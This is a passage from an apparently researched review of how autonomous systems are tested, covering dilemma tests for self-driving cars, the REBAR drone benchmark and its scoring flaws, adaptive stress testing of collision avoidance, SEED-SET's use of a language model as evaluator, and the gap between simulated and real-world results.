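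A perception fault can still cause harm. Software that fails to detect children more often will injure more of them, whatever its designers intended, and a paired test is a good way to find such a fault. But to fix it, the engineers would need to collect more pictures of children, and adjusting the planner's priorities would not help.

The starting speed is also a problem. With the same braking, a car needs about four times as much room to stop from 100 km/h as from 50 km/h. By the EU expert group's standard, a car's choice in a dilemma is acceptable only if it behaved properly beforehand, and a car that approaches a zebra crossing at 100 km/h has not. However, the tester set the speed in this test, so it could not measure whether the software would have slowed down, which is more useful to know.

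### Which of the four principles are disputed

Tang and colleagues wanted principles that almost everyone accepts, so they drew on the Moral Machine, the German ethics code and two general theories of human values. Putting people before animals comes closest to being such a principle, since Moral Machine players and the German commission agree on it.

The other three relations are more doubtful. Equal treatment follows the German code, but the players strongly preferred to spare the young. A car that reliably sacrificed the adult would fail this relation and pass one based on the game. Tang and colleagues rely on the game's results for sparing people and saving more lives, but not for age. That may well be right, but it is their own moral judgement and doesn't follow from those results.

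Minimising casualties is popular, but the German commission could not fully agree on it.

The fourth principle is the most disputable. Tang and colleagues base it on a survey question in which a girl is crossing on red straight ahead of the car and an elderly woman is crossing on green in the lane it could swerve into. 86% of respondents chose to go straight on and hit the girl. They may have wanted to protect the woman because she was obeying the signal, or they may have thought that cars shouldn't swerve into people. The principle would also disadvantage those least able to follow traffic rules the most, including small children.

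The third and fourth principles can also conflict, for example if three people are crossing on red and one is crossing on green. When Tang and colleagues test the third relation, they keep all other attributes the same in both lanes. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it also means that the test never covers such conflicts, where a car most needs an order of priority.

### From five principles to 135 measurements

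*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks broad principles into many small behaviours that a computer can check in a log, rather than asking whom a machine would spare. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded the work. The first system tested was a program that flies a small drone in search of military targets, such as a mobile radar.

The five principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They come from a 2019 report by an advisory board to the US Department of Defense. Diller and colleagues divided the principles into 43 "key attributes", such as object detection. The attributes depend on 121 behaviours, such as detecting the objects that matter to the task, and the behaviours depend on 135 "observables", such as detecting a particular vehicle. One behaviour can count towards several attributes, and one attribute towards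 several principles.

A tester describes a mission in ordinary English, for instance with one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model turns this description into a specification for the simulator, and other software generates up to tens of thousands of variations. The tester can also replace the drone's own image recognition with perfect detections. This check would have clarified the case of the woman and the girl.

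Every observable is pass or fail. To pass on vehicle detection, the drone must recognise the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which it is in view, with a confidence above 0.35. Each observable also gets a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the simulated conditions and not on the drone. Diller and colleagues give this example for detecting vehicles:

| Condition | Setting | Difficulty |
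|---|---|---|
| Hours from solar noon | 5 | about 66 |
| Rain level | 1 | 20 |
| Fog level | 2 | 30 |
| Altitude | 3,000 metres | about 51 |

The overall difficulty is the lowest of the four, 20, because success under these conditions shows only that the drone can cope with light rain, and a higher rating would overstate its ability. This rule is suitably cautious when a drone passes, but it can mislead when one fails. On a dry day with the thickest fog on the scale, the rain column gives a difficulty of 10, so a drone that can't find a vehicle in the fog appears to have failed one of the easiest tests.

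Diller and colleagues call this number "ethical difficulty", but in this example it measures how hard it is to see. Finding a radar on a clear day would be rated easy even if the radar stood beside a school. Other observables can have their own factors, and the drone test varied the number of civilians and how close they were.

### How failing an easy item raises the score

For each run, the benchmark combines the observables into a score and a "confidence", which is the share of observables that the drone achieved. The score of a behaviour is the lowest difficulty among the observables it passed, and the score of an attribute is the lowest score among its behaviours. The benchmark leaves failed observables out of the score. (There is also a small adjustment for passing by a wide or narrow margin, which the worked example omits.)

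In the example, an attribute rests on two behaviours. The first depends on two observables, with difficulties of 30 and 80, and the second on one observable with a difficulty of 50. The drone achieves all three observables in the first run but fails the easiest one in the second.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| First behaviour | min(30, 80) = 30 | 80 |
| Second behaviour | 50 | 50 |
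| Attribute score | min(30, 50) = 30 | min(80, 50) = 50 |
| Attribute confidence | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 66.7% |

The final score is the average of the two runs, (30 + 50) ÷ 2 = 40, and the final confidence is 83.3%. The drone did worse in the second run, yet its score rose from 30 to 50. A drone that managed only the hardest observable would score 80, with a confidence of 33.3%.

Diller and colleagues chose this method to show successes and failures separately, and anyone who reads both the score and the confidence can tell that something went wrong. But people who compare products like to have one number, and the score alone ranks the worst drone first. Multiplying the score by the confidence still puts the run with a failure (50 × 0.667 = 33.3) ahead of the perfect run (30 × 1 = 30).

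The confidence figure also has a weakness, because it treats all failures alike. If a drone achieved 134 of the 135 observables and failed only to hold back near civilians, its overall confidence would be 99.3%, counting each observable once. The published rule for confidence also differs from the example. The rule counts the items directly below each node, and both behaviours still have a score in the second run, so it would give the attribute 2/2, or 100%. The example counts observables instead, which is clearly better because the attribute's confidence then reflects the failure.

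Scoring a failure as zero would stop the score from rising, but failing even a trivial item would then reduce the attribute to zero for that run. It would probably be better to keep the two numbers for general progress and publish a separate list of observables that a system must never fail. Whoever wrote that list would have to decide which values matter most, which averaging does not require.

### What the drone did near bystanders

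Diller and colleagues ran the drone in 215 configurations. They varied its direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and the number and distance of civilians, which produced 12 levels of difficulty. The drone recognised targets, civilians and other objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets when bystanders were close, even at low difficulty. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

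This result is more useful to an engineer than the case of the girl on the zebra crossing, because the benchmark scored recognition and restraint separately. The drone recognised the civilians but still marked the target, so better cameras would not help.

A careful reader of the design could have predicted this gap, however. The conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target are all about being sure what the target is: high confidence, views from several angles, and the same label in consecutive frames. None of them concerns who is standing nearby. The program was also a simple one that the researchers had set up themselves. Finding such a gap would be more impressive in a system whose design nobody outside the company that built it can read.

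A simulated flight may also be unable to test some of the five principles. The "responsible" principle calls for users to exercise judgement, and the "equitable" principle calls for organisations to take steps against bias. "Governable" includes being able to switch the system off, and Diller and colleagues admit that a simulation can't measure whether a physical kill switch works. They add that experts need to do a great deal of work to break down the principles, and would have to repeat it for a new kind of mission.

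### Dilemmas or everyday common sense

Some researchers think testers should not spend time on dilemmas at all. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* calls them "too contrived to be of practical use". According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), a driver faces a dilemma only if they notice the coming collision early enough to consider alternatives, have only one alternative, which also kills someone, and still have time to steer into it.

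De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) argue in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* that examiners should test a car's common sense directly, as part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road. We presume that a person who passes a driving test has the common sense to behave acceptably in situations the test didn't cover, but we can't yet presume this of a car. They would keep the idea of using a revealing situation to diagnose how a driver behaves, but substantially change the premises of the dilemmas.

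Defenders of dilemma tests reply that rare cases still occur in large fleets, and Tang and colleagues call such cases "inevitable given the number of vehicles on the road". The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a forced choice between victims arises once in a billion miles. At its late 2025 rate of two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would encounter one about every ten years, and a fleet a hundred times as large would encounter about ten a year.

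But that larger fleet would drive about 10 billion miles a year. If it overtook a cyclist every 100 miles, and leaving more room prevented one serious injury per million overtakings, that change would prevent about 100 serious injuries a year. Perfect choices in the ten dilemmas might save ten or twenty people. These numbers are invented, and a different guess about how often dilemmas occur would change the comparison. But a larger fleet also multiplies the everyday cases, so its size justifies running some dilemma tests without showing that they deserve priority.

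Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives a reply that doesn't depend on how often trolley cases occur. No real gas is an ideal gas, yet the ideal gas law helps to explain how real gases behave. Similarly, an artificial case can show which features of an action matter morally. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a car brakes, the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, but the car could instead accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. Most of us would think it permissible to brake. If that's right, minimising harm can't be the only thing that matters, and a designer who has given a car no other aim should reconsider that choice.

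This is a good argument for using dilemmas at the design stage, but a weaker one for running them in a simulator. The Munich planner would brake in Keeling's case, but only because it does not account for collisions that don't involve its own car. An oracle that checked only the car's behaviour would pass the planner, even though the planner left the pedestrians out of its calculation.

Tests of everyday driving have a practical advantage because traffic law supplies much of the oracle, the standard for judging the vehicle's behaviour. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* objects that dilemmas treat the design of cars as a purely moral problem, when it also needs political agreement. Road rules already have that agreement. However, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous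 Everyday Scenarios* that routine decisions such as overtaking a cyclist often have no clearly best answer, so a tester still has to decide how much room is enough.

It also isn't obvious which everyday situations to include. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) reports an estimate that traditional testing could take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles, to cover everything a car may encounter. The university's researchers instead pick a relatively small number of scenarios from a large database of human driving. According to Virginia Tech, the selection includes both ordinary situations and rare, dangerous ones. Automated searches can add situations that no human driver has recorded.

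The paired method also works without a dilemma. A tester could start the car 120 metres from the zebra crossing at 50 km/h, with plenty of room to stop, and run the scenario many times with a woman stepping out and many times with a girl. Suppose the car always stops, but on average begins to brake 45 metres before the woman and only 38 metres before the girl. An oracle that checks for collisions would pass every run, but the comparison would show that the car begins to brake 7 metres closer to the girl. If the difference disappears when the simulator supplies perfect detections, the engineers know they need to improve the car's perception.

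## Searching a simulator for the paths that lead to a dilemma

A tester who compares how a car brakes for a woman and for a girl already suspects a problem. Simulating random, ordinary traffic until the car fails could reveal problems that nobody suspects, but a good car fails so rarely that this would take a very long time.

### Why random testing takes so long

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a serious failure in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run of *n* miles, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

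$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a failure happens less than once in 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a failure. At Waymo's late-2025 pace of two million miles a week, that would take almost three years. A simulator running in real time at an average of 30 mph would need 10 million hours, or about 14 months on a thousand computers. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and strictly speaking, the count must restart with each new version of the software.

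A car also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. One that just meets the target, averaging one failure per 100 million miles, has only a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure, and one that is ten times safer still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. Even a test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. It doesn't show how the car would fail, which engineers need to know to fix it.

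### A game against the tested system

In adaptive stress testing, a search program tries to make the tested system fail. At each step, it chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a change in a pedestrian's pace or an error in a sensor reading, and the tested system responds as it normally would. The search program earns a reward for causing a failure, and a bigger one if the disturbances were ordinary. Without that bigger reward, it could make an oncoming driver swerve into the car at the last moment. Engineers would learn very little from that, because almost any car would crash.

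Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward at each step as

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here *R*_E is a fixed reward, *d* is the distance by which the run missed a failure, and *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability of disturbance *x* in situation *s*. Subtracting *d* penalizes near misses less than wide ones, so the search can improve before it finds any failure.

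Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total ranks failures by how probable the whole path was. Suppose the search finds two paths on which the car hits someone. On the first, a pedestrian speeds up, a sensor reading is slightly off and a cyclist drifts outwards, each with a probability of 0.1. The path's probability is 0.001, and the logarithm of that is −6.9. On the second, the only disturbance is a child running into the road, which has a probability of 0.005 and a logarithm of −5.3. The search ranks the second path higher because it is five times as probable, even though its one disturbance is rarer than any of the three on the first.

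The reward for a failure has to be large. If *R*_E were 0, a quiet run in which the car missed everyone by 3 metres would score about −3, which is higher than both crashes. With an *R*_E of 100, the crashes score 94.7 and 93.1.

The ranking also depends on the probabilities testers put into the simulator. If the real chance of the child running out were 0.0005, the logarithm would fall to −7.6 and the first path would be more likely. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, acknowledge that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. They also warn that a search can settle on a failure that is more probable than similar ones but may not be the most probable overall.

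They argue that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound for all the others. This is true of each path separately but not of their total. A thousand paths with a probability of 0.0001 each add up to 0.1, twenty times the probability of the child's path. Estimating how often a system fails is therefore a further task, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes it as a separate tier of testing in an article on a survey of these methods.

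### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It was due to replace the older TCAS system. The simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X's instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled only the pilots' other actions.

The prototype came as a sealed program whose internal state nobody outside could read or reset. Lee and colleagues therefore let the search choose seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying them. It builds a tree of the seeds it has tried, and at each fork it normally picks the branch with the highest value of

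$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where *Q* is the branch's average reward so far, *N* is the number of visits to the fork, *n* is the number of times the search has tried that branch, and *c* sets how much it explores. Lee and colleagues set *c* to 100. At a fork with 100 visits, a branch tried 50 times gets a bonus of 30, and one tried 5 times gets 96. The search picks the neglected branch unless its average reward is at least 66 points worse. From time to time it also adds a new branch, and beyond the edge of the tree it plays out the flight at random.

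Two aircraft had a near collision if they came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. When Lee and colleagues ran random sampling on the two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time, it found no near collisions.

These percentages are not failure rates, because the aircraft started in positions that were likely to bring them close together, and the search then looked for ways to make them nearly collide. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters were not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed a near collision.

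The paths are more useful than the percentages. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction, and that pilot then began to climb towards the other aircraft from below. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs. Normally, one that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they go around it, but here all three received conflicting messages. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

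Other paths were less informative. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another that was about to pass. Real pilots rarely do this, partly because the system warns them about nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction. The simulator left out those warnings, which Lee and colleagues say made such manoeuvres look more likely than they are. Designers could make the system intervene earlier, but pilots would then get more needless alerts. Choosing when it should intervene is a judgement about acceptable risk, like setting the safety distance in a car's planner.

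### Failures that only the new version has

A new version of a system can be safer on average and still fail where the old one coped. Lee and colleagues' comparative variant looks for such cases by running two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one containing the new system and one the old. Let *F* be the score for how a run ends, which is *R*_E for a failure and −*d* for a miss. The search maximises

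$$F_{\text{new}}-F_{\text{old}}+\sum\left(\log p_{\text{new}}+\log p_{\text{old}}\right)$$

A run scores highest when the disturbances are ordinary, the new system fails, and the old one avoids a collision by a wide margin. If both systems fail, the two failures cancel out in the score.

ACAS X had reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS in large sets of simulated encounters. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for cases where ACAS X did worse, and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. They then repeated the search with the two systems swapped.

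| | Paths with a near collision | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Only ACAS X fails | 28 | 10 |
| Only TCAS fails | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the number of paths, which is 39% higher for TCAS. The number of encounters, which is more than twice as high for TCAS, is probably a better guide, because several of the ten paths from one encounter may be small variations on the same failure.

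Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because the system gives its instructions later than TCAS does, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In one case, TCAS prevented the near collision by instructing both aircraft earlier.

This comparison suits software that changes every few weeks. Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses after an update to how they predicted other road users' intentions. A search that used the previous version as the baseline and counted passing an extended stop arm as a failure would have looked for that change. It could have found the change only if the simulated street contained a school bus and something that the software might treat as blocked by the car.

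### When the search blames the pedestrian

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 25 mph. The search controlled how the pedestrians moved and added errors to the car's sensor readings. The driving software was deliberately basic and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

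The table compares the tree search with a neural network that learned by trial and error which disturbances to choose. It gives the number of simulator steps each method used and a score for the collision path it found. A score closer to zero means more ordinary behaviour.

| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, network | Score, tree search | Score, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
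| One pedestrian, starting 2 metres further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues write that the network needed less than 1% as many steps as the tree search. That holds for the first and third scenarios, but in the second the network needed 43% as many. They also multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to allow for the repeated runs needed to have confidence in it. A single tree search took about 18,500 steps to find a collision in the second scenario, far fewer than the network. The network's better scores are stronger evidence for it than the step counts, though much of the gap in scores comes from small sensor errors that the tree search failed to remove from its paths.

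The car's behaviour in these collisions matters more here than the speed of the search. In the first and third scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for both and say that the paths don't show the designer what to improve. In the second, the pedestrian did nothing unusual and just kept walking, which is why the score is so close to zero. The car hit the pedestrian because it ignored people on the pavement, a fault with an obvious remedy.

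The search treated all three collisions as equally good results because it was set up to look for any collision. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. That would require a definition of responsibility precise enough for a computer to apply, which they left to future work.

### Treating the dilemma as the failure

Testers can use the same search to look for an ethical failure if they can define one. In *Using Adaptive Stress Testing to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, Reuel, Koren and colleagues (2022) propose searching for dilemmas, which are situations in which every available action breaks at least one ethical rule. The search would look for the most probable path into a dilemma, and designers would then change the system so that it leaves the path in time, with the aim of avoiding dilemmas instead of solving them.

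In an invented example, a car is driving at 50 km/h past a row of parked vans, with a cyclist alongside on the left. A child steps out 10 metres ahead, but the car needs about 20 metres to stop, so it will hit the child, the cyclist or a van with someone inside. There is no agreed rule for choosing among them, but the designers can work backwards along the path to find how the car could have avoided the choice. At 33 km/h, it could have stopped in under 10 metres. A planner that slowed to that speed whenever it had vans on one side and a cyclist on the other would not face this choice.

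Searching for the paths that lead to a dilemma fits the EU expert group's view that a car's conduct in a dilemma depends on what it did beforehand. It also avoids much of the dispute over test oracles, because the tester never has to say whom the car should hit.

One weakness of the proposal is that adaptive stress testing returns the most probable failure, whether it is serious or trivial. If "do not cross a solid line" and "do not hold up traffic" are both on the list of rules, the most probable dilemma will be a car stuck behind a delivery van, and the search will keep improving that path without ever finding the dilemma involving the child. Testers would need to search separately for conflicts between the most serious rules, so they would still have to rank the rules, though in less detail than a planner does.

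The slides for *Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas* present the definitions and a "toy simulator idea" but no results. They list what was still missing, including simulators for ethical decisions and well-defined rules for each setting. The method also ignored the later effects of an immediate decision. This is a serious gap because an action that breaks no rule now can leave the car with no acceptable option two seconds later. A search limited to the present step would find the dilemma but not the earlier decision that made it unavoidable.

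### Choosing tests by what people value

Reuel and colleagues' search needs a list of rules before it starts. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to learn what a stakeholder cares about during testing. It assumes each simulation takes substantial resources, so the program has to choose its tests carefully.

SEED-SET uses two linked statistical models. The first predicts the measurable outcomes of a scenario, such as cost or damage, and the second predicts how highly a stakeholder would score those outcomes. People find it hard to give an outcome a number, so an evaluator compares two sets of outcomes and says which is preferable, and the second model learns from these answers. It allows for inconsistent answers, so when two sets have nearly equal scores, it gives each a probability of about one half of being preferred. Both models are Gaussian processes, which give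 a prediction for an untested case together with its uncertainty.

Splitting the problem in two makes it much easier to learn preferences from few examples. One scenario has 40 adjustable numbers but only four outcomes, so the preferences depend on four numbers instead of 40 and take far fewer comparisons to learn.

To pick its next tests, the program looks for scenarios *x* with the highest value of

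$$V(x)=I(g_x;y)+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,I(h_y;z)+\mathbb{E}[h_y]\,\big]$$

The first term is the information that running the scenario would add to the first model, *g*, about the outcomes *y*. The second is the information that a comparison would add to the second model, *h*, about the stakeholder's score *z*. The third is the score that the program currently predicts. The formula balances exploring unfamiliar scenarios against pursuing ones that match the stakeholder's criterion.

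In an invented example, an unfamiliar scenario has terms of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and a familiar one with a high expected score has terms of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 1.3 and 1.1, so the program runs the unfamiliar one. But comparisons show only which outcome is better, and the unit of the score is a convention. Doubling the scale would double the third terms and bring the totals to 1.5 and 2.0, so the program would run the familiar one. The balance between exploring unfamiliar scenarios and pursuing high scores therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, much as weighing two moral theories depends on how one converts between their scales.

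### A power grid, a fire and a route

Parashar and colleagues tried the program on three main problems. The first was where to install local energy equipment on a standard model of a power network with 5 or 30 connection points. According to the project's web page, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, such decisions affect who gets reliable electricity, who pays more and which neighbourhood is protected from blackouts. The four outcomes were voltage evenness, cost, service to rural or neglected areas, and resilience. The criterion ranked service to rural or neglected areas first and cost second, and ignored the other two.

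The second problem involved a drone that flies around burning buildings and decides whether to spray each one with a chemical or keep looking. The outcomes were damage from the chemical, damage from fire and the risk of the fire spreading. The third involved software that plans routes through a city with schools and busy pavements.

The studies use "preferred" in opposite senses. In the power grid study, the program searched for outcomes that the stakeholder would like. In the drone study, Parashar and colleagues wanted difficult tests, so high chemical damage and a high risk of spread counted as preferred. The route planner's criterion also favoured bad results. Either choice can be useful, but only a search for bad outcomes resembles a search for failures. The power grid study is also closer to designing a grid than to testing a machine that designs one, because the program itself chose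 where to put the equipment and the outcomes came from a standard calculation.

Parashar and colleagues report that SEED-SET produced up to twice as many optimal tests as the methods they compared it with, and 1.25 times the coverage of possible scenarios. The advantage was clearest on large problems. On the small power network, a single model that predicted preferences directly from the scenario did fairly well, but worse than SEED-SET. On the large network, that model could not handle the 40 numbers. In the drone study, removing either the two learning terms or the expected score from the formula made the results worse, so the combination seems to matter.

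"Optimal" here means a high value on a scoring formula that Parashar and colleagues wrote themselves. For the power grid, the formula subtracts half the cost from the service to neglected areas. The evaluator received a slightly different criterion, which was to compare service first and consider cost only if the two options were within 0.5 of each other. Suppose one option scores 3 for service and 5 for cost, and another scores 2 for service and 1 for cost. The first option is better under the criterion, but it gets 0.5 under the formula and the second gets 1.5. Parashar and colleagues checked the formula against rankings built from the evaluator's own comparisons and found that the trends roughly matched. The gains are therefore probably real, though the "twice as many" figure depends on the formula.

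### A language model in place of stakeholders

Parashar and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as the evaluator because people can make only a limited number of comparisons, and unbiased experts are scarce and expensive. They gave it a description of the task, the outcomes of two scenarios and a criterion in plain English, and it answered "1" or "2".

In the drone study, changing the prompt, the model or the randomness of its answers made a negligible difference to the average score. The average was 5.23 with the standard settings and between 5.26 and 5.40 with the changes, a small difference compared with the spread of about 0.6 in each case.

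This shows that language models can apply a stated criterion consistently, but the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that the models judge as stakeholders would. A few lines of ordinary code would have applied "service first, then cost" just as well. A model is more useful when nobody can write the criterion down, but that is also when testers have the least reason to assume that its judgments match those of the people affected.

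One experiment came close to such a case. The model had to find a compromise on the large power network that was fair to a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator. When both operators cared about cost, the program settled on cheap options with poor service to neglected areas. When Parashar and colleagues removed cost from the utility operator's concerns, spending and service both rose. This is a reasonable response to a change in what people want, but it suggests that the result depends on how many parties raise a concern, so whoever lists the stakeholders has a large influence on what counts as fair. Residents of the neglected areas might dispute the list, but a model that stands in for them can't raise that objection unless someone has told it to.

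Parashar and colleagues also used real data on how people travelled between Sydney and Melbourne. They gave the model 12 travellers as examples, then had it select which of two simulated travellers was more likely to fly. The simulated travellers it selected resembled real air passengers in journey time and group size, but they waited 87 minutes on average, compared with 47 in the data. Parashar and colleagues attribute this difference to the simulator. Predicting who will fly is also much easier than judging whose electricity supply matters most.

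### Unforeseen combinations without unforeseen ingredients

Chuchu Fan, the senior researcher on SEED-SET, told MIT News that rules and guardrails "can only prevent the things we can imagine happening". The team wanted a systematic way to discover "unknown unknowns". Their method can find some, but it assumes that testers already know the full range of scenarios and every outcome worth measuring.

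The drone study shows what this assumption excludes. Its scenarios contain trees, houses, food courts, a petrol station and a museum, but no people. Its three outcomes measure damage and the spread of fire. A stakeholder who thought the drone should look for trapped residents first could not express that preference, however many comparisons they made. The simulated drone also flew the same circle every time. In the examples Parashar and colleagues show, the museum was always outside the drone's view, so the search could vary the building's surroundings without revealing how the drone would treat the museum.

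Adaptive stress testing is also limited to what the simulator models. The crossing study had no other traffic, and its pedestrians did not react to the car. The aircraft simulator had perfect sensors. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel apply the method to a ferry's collision avoidance in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, and their search can use only the vessels and disturbances in the simulator.

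A search can only combine what its simulator includes, but it can still find cases that nobody anticipated. Even thirty yes-or-no conditions have far more combinations than people could review, and a search can focus on the dangerous ones. The search found the case of three aircraft all receiving conflicting messages without anyone having to imagine it first, but it needed a simulator with three aircraft and a model of the messages. If a simulator doesn't include burst water mains, a search can't show what a car does when it meets a flood on a dry day.

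Testers can add an ingredient after a real incident reveals it, and simulators that generate their own worlds may add others. Some ingredients are hard to add because they lie outside the machine being tested. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo's cars stalled because so many of them were waiting for the same remote staff. A simulator with one car and a remote assistant who always answers at once could not produce that queue, even if it ran every possible junction.

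## Whether simulated results hold in the real world

Even when a simulator includes the right elements, it may represent them badly. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two errors it can cause. One is false confidence, when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. The other is a false alarm, when the system fails only in simulation and engineers spend time on a defect the car doesn't have.

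Automated searches probably make false alarms more common, because a search rewarded for every failure will exploit a flaw in the simulator as readily as a flaw in the car. If simulated pedestrians sometimes vanish from the camera image for a few frames, the search will find the moment when that causes a crash.

### The same courses, real and simulated

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) produced both errors with a model car on an indoor track. They tested two driving programs. One was a neural network, trained on real laps in the same room, that steered directly from camera images. The other located obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them.

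Each program drove the real car and a simulated copy of it. In a third setup, called mixed reality, the real car drove in the real room while software added virtual objects to its sensor data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Course | Program | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
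| Easy | Lidar | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder | Lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Different room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Different room | Lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated one in 5 of 29, but the two never failed in the same test. The simulator therefore predicted none of the real failures, and the failures it did predict were all false alarms. Comparing only the totals would make it seem fairly accurate.

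The researchers traced most of this to the sensor data. On the harder course, they also let the real car drive while the camera program received only simulated images. The program again failed all five runs, so the images were enough to cause the false alarm. For the lidar program, they bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, so its earlier crashes came from faulty perception. The fault had not shown up in simulation because the lidar data there was cleaner.

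The simulated car's mechanics were wrong too. It travelled 30% further than the real car on the same throttle commands, and the radius of its left turns was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Despite these large errors, the simulated car also completed all eight runs when it had perfect obstacle positions, so in that test at least, the errors didn't change the result.

Tests with a model car on a few indoor courses show that a simulator can underestimate how well one program performs in the real world and overestimate another on the same course. They can't show how often simulators mislead the makers of full-size cars.

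### A street in Munich

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a full-size Volkswagen on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. A neural network used camera images to steer the car past parked vehicles at a fixed 20 km/h. The car completed all three real runs.

The researchers then rebuilt the street in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. With CARLA's ordinary graphics, the car failed all three runs within the first quarter of the route, leaving the road twice and crashing once. The researchers then replaced the graphics with images made by Gaussian splatting, a technique that fits a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs to recorded photographs so that software can draw the scene from new positions. With these images, the car completed all three runs.

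The simulated test now gave the same verdict as the real one, but the simulated car took a different path. It was outside the study's driving corridor in 67% of its recorded positions, by about half a metre on average when it was outside, while the real car never left the corridor. Half a metre matters a great deal to a tester checking how much room the car leaves a cyclist, since the whole safety distance in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* was 0.3 metres. It may not matter to a tester who only checks whether the car reaches the end of the street.

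A tester who knows about such an error can require a wider margin. If a car should leave a cyclist at least 1 metre, and the simulator can be wrong by half a metre in either direction, the car might have to leave 1.5 metres in simulation to pass the test. This reduces false confidence, but it can also fail a car that would leave 1.2 metres on a real road.

### From a bad image to a wrong verdict

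Testers measure errors in simulated sensor data by comparing it with real data from the same viewpoint. They can compare the pixels, or run the same detection software on both and count what it detects in each. In the Munich study, splatting reduced one standard measure of the difference between two sets of images by 85%. But a more realistic image is only useful to a tester if it makes the test result more accurate.

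In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a chain of cause and effect in which an error in the simulated data may change how the car drives, and that change may alter the test result. More realistic tree bark would probably make no difference, but a delay of a tenth of a second can turn a near miss into a collision.

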